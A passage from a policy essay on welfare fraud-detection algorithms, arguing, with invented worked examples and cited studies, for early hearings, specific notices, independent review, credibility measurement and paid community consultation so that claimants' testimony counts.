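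Jobseekers had little chance of challenging this because the ministry kept the formula secret, arguing that people who knew it would manipulate their answers. According to HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen*, applicants did not know how the profiling worked and found it difficult to change their category, but they tried to game the system anyway. Secrecy therefore did not prevent false testimony and may have encouraged it, since applicants had to guess which facts counted and what the official wanted to hear. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that about a third of the unemployed were excluded from most programmes and could not appeal, a larger share than the ministry's formula was supposed to produce.

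Jobseekers' accounts of the system had little to do with its end. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the list of personal data the offices could use had to be set by statute, and the ministry had set it by regulation. The government withdrew the profiling the following year. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out that parliament could have put the same list in a statute and left the hidden quotas untouched.

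## Changing review and consultation so that testimony counts

A Polish jobseeker needed both an interview that could correct her classification and a say in the quotas that affected everyone's classification. Governments can offer both by changing how officials review cases and how agencies consult communities. These changes take time and money, and some would let a few more false claims through.

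### Hearing people before they lose anything

An agency should get a person's side of the story before it stops her payment or demands money back. Writing to her is not enough, because under Robodebt and MIDAS, agencies sent letters and then counted silence against people. If she doesn't reply, the official should try to reach her another way, such as by phone, and look for evidence from someone else, such as her employer, before acting.

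The harm of a wrong accusation often outlasts the accusation. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a law review article about fraud detection algorithms in welfare, lists bankruptcy, job loss and psychological trauma among the consequences for thousands of wrongly accused people. A refund years later repairs little of this harm. Early hearings might prevent mistakes, since many claimants in Michigan could presumably have given the agency the facts they later presented on appeal.

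The obvious objection to waiting for a person's answer is that the agency may keep paying dishonest people in the meantime. How much this matters depends on how many of the people it suspects are dishonest. In an invented example, a benefits office has 1,000 claims, of which 30 are wrongful. A model flags 60 percent of the wrongful claims and 10 percent of the proper ones, or 18 wrongful and 97 proper claims. Each claim is worth €1,000 a month, and a hearing takes a month to arrange. If the office keeps paying the flagged claims, it spends €18,000 on wrongful ones and may recover some of it. If it suspends them, it withholds €97,000 from people who are entitled to the money, so with this model it should keep paying.

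Some decisions can't wait. A call screener who hears that a small child is alone tonight should send someone before getting the mother's explanation, and the agency should then hear from the mother as soon as possible. Waiting itself harms a defendant in jail, who stays locked up in the meantime.

### How much an account should change the official's mind

An official in the same office who ignores a flagged claimant is usually ignoring an honest person. Of the 115 flagged claims, 18 are wrongful, so a flag raises the probability that a claim is wrongful from 3 percent to about 16 percent. That is a big increase, but about five out of six flagged people are still honest.

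One of them explains that the computer treated two months of overtime as her regular income, and she names her employer and the dates. Suppose 80 percent of honest claimants could give an account this specific, but only 20 percent of dishonest ones. The account is then four times likelier to come from an honest person. About 78 honest claimants and 4 dishonest ones would give it. In terms of odds:

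*odds that the claim is wrongful = (18 ÷ 97) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.046*

This is a probability of about 4 percent. A reviewer who ignores her account stays at 16 percent. If the office investigates any claim above 10 percent, the reviewer who ignores her account will investigate her and a reviewer who listens will not. A reviewer who gives her account less weight, treating it as only twice as likely to come from an honest person as from a dishonest one, arrives at about 8 percent.

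The four-to-one ratio is an assumption, and it would be lower if the story were vague or if dishonest claimants learned what to say. If 60 percent of dishonest claimants could produce the same account, the probability would drop only from 16 to 12 percent. This is a serious problem for any agency that judges people by how convincing they sound. The best protection is to ask for details that an official can check, and then check them. Even with the original ratio, the office would have to believe about four dishonest people to spare 78 honest ones.

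Silence is also evidence, if everyone has had a real chance to speak. In this example, 43 percent of people who give no such account have wrongful claims. If the office's letters reach only half the people, the figure falls to 22 percent, because most of the silent people are honest and never knew about the question. An agency that can't show its letters arrive should therefore conclude much less from a missing reply.

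### Grounds that a person can answer

The claimant could explain the overtime only if she knew which figure the office doubted, so a useful notice would identify the disputed fact, its source and the evidence that would settle it. For example, the office could write that her employer's tax return shows €2,400 for March and ask for her March payslip. She could not respond to a risk score of 0.8 alone, because it would not identify the disputed figure.

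A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed a result. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) warns that such explanations are unlikely to be enough alone, since people have to find and scrutinise the right ones. For example, a lower income, fewer past addresses or a longer tenancy might each have prevented the same flag, but perhaps only the income figure is wrong. The paper therefore proposes giving people case workers with legal, statistical and practical knowledge, who would help them question the system several times. It compares the case worker to a physician who helps a patient work out what is relevant, and accepts that this support needs more resources.

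Kolářová and Schmude (2025) argue in a position paper, *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, that people need reasons why a decision is acceptable as well as an explanation of it. A claimant might learn from an explanation that moving house three times raised her score. A justification would have to include reasons for counting house moves at all, and she could dispute those reasons even if the records were correct.

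In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors, who help people deal with agencies, on an interface for understanding and contesting the output of a welfare fraud detection system. They analysed what the counsellors needed to know, turned this into requirements, then designed and evaluated rough and more finished versions of the interface.

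The counsellors prioritised information about the procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions. They wanted explanations to be short, easy to understand and sensitive to how clients might feel. Sensitivity matters because a client who reads that she resembles known fraudsters may be too frightened to continue. Conversational explanations let counsellors ask their own questions, and explanations in general could bring out reasons for contesting a decision. Schmude and colleagues conclude that human intervention remains crucial. Their evaluation is useful evidence about what counsellors need, but it would take a trial with real cases to show whether the interface gets more wrongful flags removed.

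Many people would also need the counsellor, whatever the interface looked like. In *Contestability on the Margins*, a study of how people contest decisions in public services, some participants could not speak in a way that convinced officials, and applicants in India might be ignored. They could contest decisions because of "accompaniment", the study's term for open-ended support from intermediaries who helped them write effective appeals and feel safer making them. Such support could also help people who hold back because they expect hostility. But if only some claimants find a helper, the others may fall further behind, so the agency should offer one in its first letter.

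Agencies should also test a notice by asking readers which document they would send, rather than whether they understand it. In a 2024 study by Schmude and three colleagues, people without technical training became more confident after hearing explanations of an AI system but had difficulty assessing their own understanding.

### Judging the case before seeing the score

Officials who use a risk score could read the file and the person's account and write down a provisional decision before looking at the score. An official who has seen a high score may read an honest explanation as an excuse. Officials who change their provisional decision after seeing the score should record why, and the agency could later check whether those changes were mostly corrections or mostly mistakes.

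Allegheny County's screeners worked in roughly this order when they used the first version of its tool. Their success in catching scores that were too low doesn't show that the order helped, because they also had other advantages. The order probably matters most for very high and very low scores, since the workers Eiermann and colleagues studied ignored scores in between.

The extra step takes a few minutes, and a rushed official may write down anything to get to the score. It also works badly when the official receives only flagged files, since she already knows each one is suspicious. The agency could mix in files that the model had not flagged. In the invented office, adding 115 of these at random would lower the share of wrongful claims in the pile from 16 to about 9 percent and give some idea of what the model misses. For these added files, the official should contact the claimant only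 if she finds a problem, to avoid bothering people nobody suspects.

### Recording why an account failed

An official who rejects what a claimant says should write down which part she disbelieved and what contradicts it. The reason should be specific enough for the claimant to dispute, such as "the employer's March payroll shows no overtime" rather than "insufficient evidence." In Poland, caseworkers had to justify themselves only when they disagreed with the computer, which made agreeing easier. If an agency asked for reasons only when officials disagreed with the claimant, tired staff might accept false accounts to save time. It would be better to ask for one or two sentences whether the official accepts or rejects the account.

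The record should also contain the claimant's own words. *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (Ajmani, Bhatt and DeVito, 2025) argues that researchers who study marginalised people should start from the community's vocabulary, and proposes a method in which participants check how the researchers represent them. The paper is about research, mainly on trans women, but a benefits office could similarly read its summary back to the claimant and let her correct it. This might have helped Carmita Wood, whose reason for leaving her job had no accepted name. But free text is hard to sort, so someone has to read it.

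### Why the second reviewer has to be independent

Suppose an official makes the wrong decision in 20 percent of cases, and so does the colleague who reviews her work. If the colleague works independently, both will be wrong in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, of cases. Now suppose the colleague copies the first decision four times out of five and thinks for herself the rest of the time. The chance that both are wrong is:

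*0.2 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.168*

Suppose the claimant sees two officials' signatures on every decision, and each official is wrong 20 percent of the time when working independently. If the second official copies the first 80 percent of the time, 168 mistakes in 1,000 decisions would get past both of them, compared with 40 if they always worked independently.

Two officials can also make the same mistake without copying each other, if both rely on the same outdated income record. The second reviewer should therefore decide the case before she sees the first reviewer's decision, and should be able to question the claimant and ask for new documents.

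The main drawback of independent review is that reviewers often disagree, and someone has to settle each disagreement. In this example, they would reach different decisions in 32 percent of cases, compared with about 6 percent when the second official mostly copies the first. An agency short of staff could reserve second reviews for decisions to stop a payment or demand money, and leave the benefit in place during a disagreement until a third official has decided. It should also be suspicious of a second reviewer who almost never disagrees with the first.

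### Measuring how much credibility people get

If officials recorded how they treated each account, an agency could look for groups whose word it discounts. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi propose a way to express this in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They compare how reliable a speaker is with how much credibility a hearer gives them:

*testimonial deficit = |reliability − credibility|*

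Suppose 80 percent of the accounts from a group of claimants are true and officials accept 60 percent of all the accounts. If these shares stand in for reliability and credibility, the deficit is 0.2. Because the deficit is an absolute value, believing people too readily could give the same number, so an agency must also record the direction. Quaresmini and colleagues count deficits as injustice only when they are systematic and follow from prejudice about people's identity.

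The agency can easily count the accounts it accepts. Reliability is much harder to measure, because the agency would have to know which accounts were true, including those it rejected and never looked at again. Appeals reveal the truth about some of these, but people who appeal are not typical. Rechecking a random sample of accepted and rejected accounts would be fairer.

Even rechecking can go wrong if the checkers share the officials' prejudice. Say 80 of 100 accounts from migrants are true and officials accept 50, a deficit of 0.3. If the checkers wrongly mark 25 of the true accounts as false because they distrust foreign payslips, reliability will appear to be 55 percent and the measured deficit will shrink to 0.05. Outside checkers with access to better evidence, such as bank or employer records, would reduce the risk.

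A group average can also hide bad judgment. Officials who accepted 80 of the 100 accounts at random would have a deficit of zero, but would reject about 16 truthful people and believe about 16 untruthful ones. The agency therefore needs to count wrong decisions as well as comparing averages.

Quaresmini and colleagues add indices from economics that measure how unevenly a system distributes credibility. The Jain index, one of these, is the square of the total credibility divided by the product of the number of people and the sum of their squared credibilities. It equals 1 when everyone receives the same amount. If an agency gave each of ten equally reliable people a credibility of 0.6, the index would be 1. If it gave six of them a credibility of 1 and the other four 0, the average credibility would still be 0.6, but the index would fall from 1 to 0.6.

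They call treating epistemic injustice as a deficit "a deliberate simplification", and demonstrate the indices in a simulation of online recommendations. The measure is therefore a proposal that a benefits agency could try, but it has no track record yet in real welfare decisions. They also mention a harm that occurs before anybody speaks, when a fraud detection system treats a group as untrustworthy by default. An agency could not detect that harm by comparing the accounts it accepted and rejected.

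### Asking communities before the contract

Even good individual hearings would leave the model in place, so agencies also need to change how they consult. They should consult residents before buying anything, so that residents don't have to argue against software already in use, as they did in Detroit. At that stage, there may be no specific product to discuss. A city could first ask residents about the purpose, then consult them again on the proposed contract, though this would add months.

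The consultation should allow "do not deploy" as an answer, and the city should announce beforehand who has the power to accept it. Green's proposal for public approval would give that power to voters or an accountable body. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) suggests that including the people a system assesses could arguably counteract epistemic harms, partly by giving them the chance to imagine alternatives. Alternatives matter because refusing a system leaves the old process running, and Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases too. Residents should be able to compare the proposal with current practice and with some other use of the money.

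The agency should then publish a reply to the reasons people gave, before the final vote. In Amsterdam, the city would have had to tell the panel why scoring every applicant was proportionate and what result would have led it to change its position. Even if the reply had only dismissed the panel's objections in polished language, the panel could have challenged the published argument before the city council.

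Agreeing on the test in advance would also help. Matias and Price (2025), in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, argue that people with experience of a system should help design, carry out and interpret evaluations of it. According to HRDAG, which Price directs, one of the five areas they say this can improve is equipoise, which here means that people who disagree commit to a shared process and accept its outcome. Amsterdam and its panel could have agreed before the pilot on how much bias would end the project, although this would not have answered an objection to scoring people at all.

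The public can help with measurement too. Researchers may use healthcare costs to measure health, for instance, and patients can point out that costs also fall when sick people stop going to the doctor. The public can also help explain a system's outputs, correct biased inferences and interpret results. Matias and Price's perspective article draws partly on their own projects, so it shows what public involvement can add but doesn't establish how often it does. Comparing evaluations with and without public involvement would provide stronger evidence.

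### Treating complaints as evidence about the system

One of HRDAG's projects used complaints against the Chicago police. The department had published its own summaries of them but not the text. HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* (2025) describes how the Invisible Institute, a journalism organisation, sued for the originals and obtained them after a judge's order in 2020. Hundreds of volunteers read and categorised complaints. Two data specialists then trained a model on those categories and used it to sort the rest.

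The project found that the department often understated how serious a complaint was. For example, volunteers read some complaints as alleging sexual assault or rape when the department had described them as something like an improper search. This finding doesn't depend on whether the allegations were true, because it concerns how the department summarized them. The volunteers also noticed many complaints that police had failed to respond to missing-person reports. No single complainant could have known how common this problem was, and its discovery led to a separate investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize.

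A benefits agency can read its own complaints without a lawsuit. It could adopt a rule that after three complaints about the same fault, it checks 50 similar files chosen at random. If the fault affected one file in 20, the check would have about an 8 percent chance of missing it completely. The check is necessary because the agency can use complaints to decide where to look, but not to work out how common a fault is. Since many people never complain, the agency should also check some files without waiting for complaints.

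Some evidence suggests that agencies don't always do this. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined an entry in an unnamed Dutch city's algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms the city uses. The entry was for Avola, which applies the legal rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers. The study had eight participants: four city employees, two staff from a municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations.

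Six of them annotated a map of Avola and the people and institutions that oversee it. Using a method from industrial safety, the researchers then named the losses the city should prevent, such as wrongly refusing someone benefits. They mapped who controls what and worked out how each safeguard could fail. In one scenario, Avola receives an outdated record, the caseworker trusts the result because the tool "implements the law", and an eligible person loses her benefit.

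The register listed two risk assessments that the city had carried out, but not their findings. De Troya and colleagues were able to read the fundamental rights assessment and found no evidence of rights violations. But the city did not track error metrics for Avola. Staff had answered the form's question about these by writing that the matter was "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The city also sent complaints to the caseworker responsible for the case, so their review was not independent. De Troya and colleagues think nobody may have combined the complaints to look for patterns. If so, the city had little basis for calling the errors marginal.

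The study covers one tool and a few participants, and it describes possible failures rather than recorded ones. It still shows that a register can list every safeguard without giving outsiders a way to tell whether any of them works. One ombudsman employee, who was more interested in how a citizen was affected, said the register offered "the illusion of explanatory power". A more useful entry would give the error rate, the number of complaints of each kind, how many the city upheld and what it changed as a result. De Troya and colleagues would direct this information mainly to ombudsmen, civil society groups, journalists and researchers, who can use it on other people's behalf.

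### Who speaks, and who pays them

Such intermediaries may not represent the people affected. An ombudsman sees many cases and has the authority to investigate, but may never have lived on benefits. In Allegheny County's early meetings, professionals seem to have taken the place of parents altogether. A city could ask ombudsmen and counsellors for evidence about the system, and ask a panel of benefit recipients, drawn by lot, whether to use the system. The panel would still have no right to consent for everyone else, so it should publish its members' disagreements along with its advice.

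Group discussion also has risks. Schmude, Koesten and two colleagues (2026) compared eight focus groups with 12 people working alone as they learned about an AI system and formed opinions of it. The groups could pool their understanding but relied heavily on social dynamics. People working alone could concentrate but had nobody to discuss the system with. A panel could have members write down their views before they meet, much as a reviewer would judge a case before seeing the score.

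Consultation also takes people's time, and those who know most about a harmful system often have the least to spare. Quaresmini and colleagues cite the philosopher Nora Berenstain's idea of epistemic exploitation, which covers making marginalised people explain their oppression to the more powerful, without pay and often in unsafe conditions. A city comes close to this when it asks a claimant to describe the worst year of her life and then ignores what she says.

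Paying members is fairly cheap. A panel of 15 people who met ten times for three hours, at €30 an hour, would cost €13,500, less than 3 percent of what Amsterdam spent on Smart Check. The fee must not reduce anyone's benefits, and it should come from the city council, so that members don't depend on the agency whose plans they are judging. Staff would cost much more. Oakland's commission had no full-time employee to obtain documents, and the Dutch city in the register study lacked the capacity to involve outsiders in its rights assessment. Partly for this reason, *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), guidance on benefits systems by the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, recommends adequate resources and structured feedback. A small town might reasonably decide that it can't afford both the algorithm and proper oversight, in which case it shouldn't buy the algorithm.

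### Trying the changes out

Several of these changes have been used in practice, but that is weaker evidence than a test. Oakland reviews technology before the council approves it, and Allegheny's screeners once recorded a judgment before they saw the score, but neither procedure had a comparison group. Schmude and colleagues evaluated their interface with counsellors, and Quaresmini and colleagues ran a simulation. The two calculations about the benefits office and the second reviewer depend on their assumptions, and real officials may behave differently.

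An agency could test the changes to review quite easily. It could use case numbers, as Dane County did, to decide which officials see the score first and which see it only after recording a provisional decision. Independent checkers who didn't know which procedure an official had followed would then reinvestigate the cases. If the new order reduced wrong decisions from 20 to 15 percent, the agency would need about 900 cases in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A large benefits office might handle that many in a few weeks. The same design would work for testing early phone calls, clearer notices or the offer of a counsellor.

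Consultation is harder to test this way, because a city buys few such systems and each is different. But before consulting anyone, the city could at least publish which parts of the plan are still open and what kind of objection would change them. Residents could then decide whether the meeting was worth attending, and check afterwards whether the city had done what it said.
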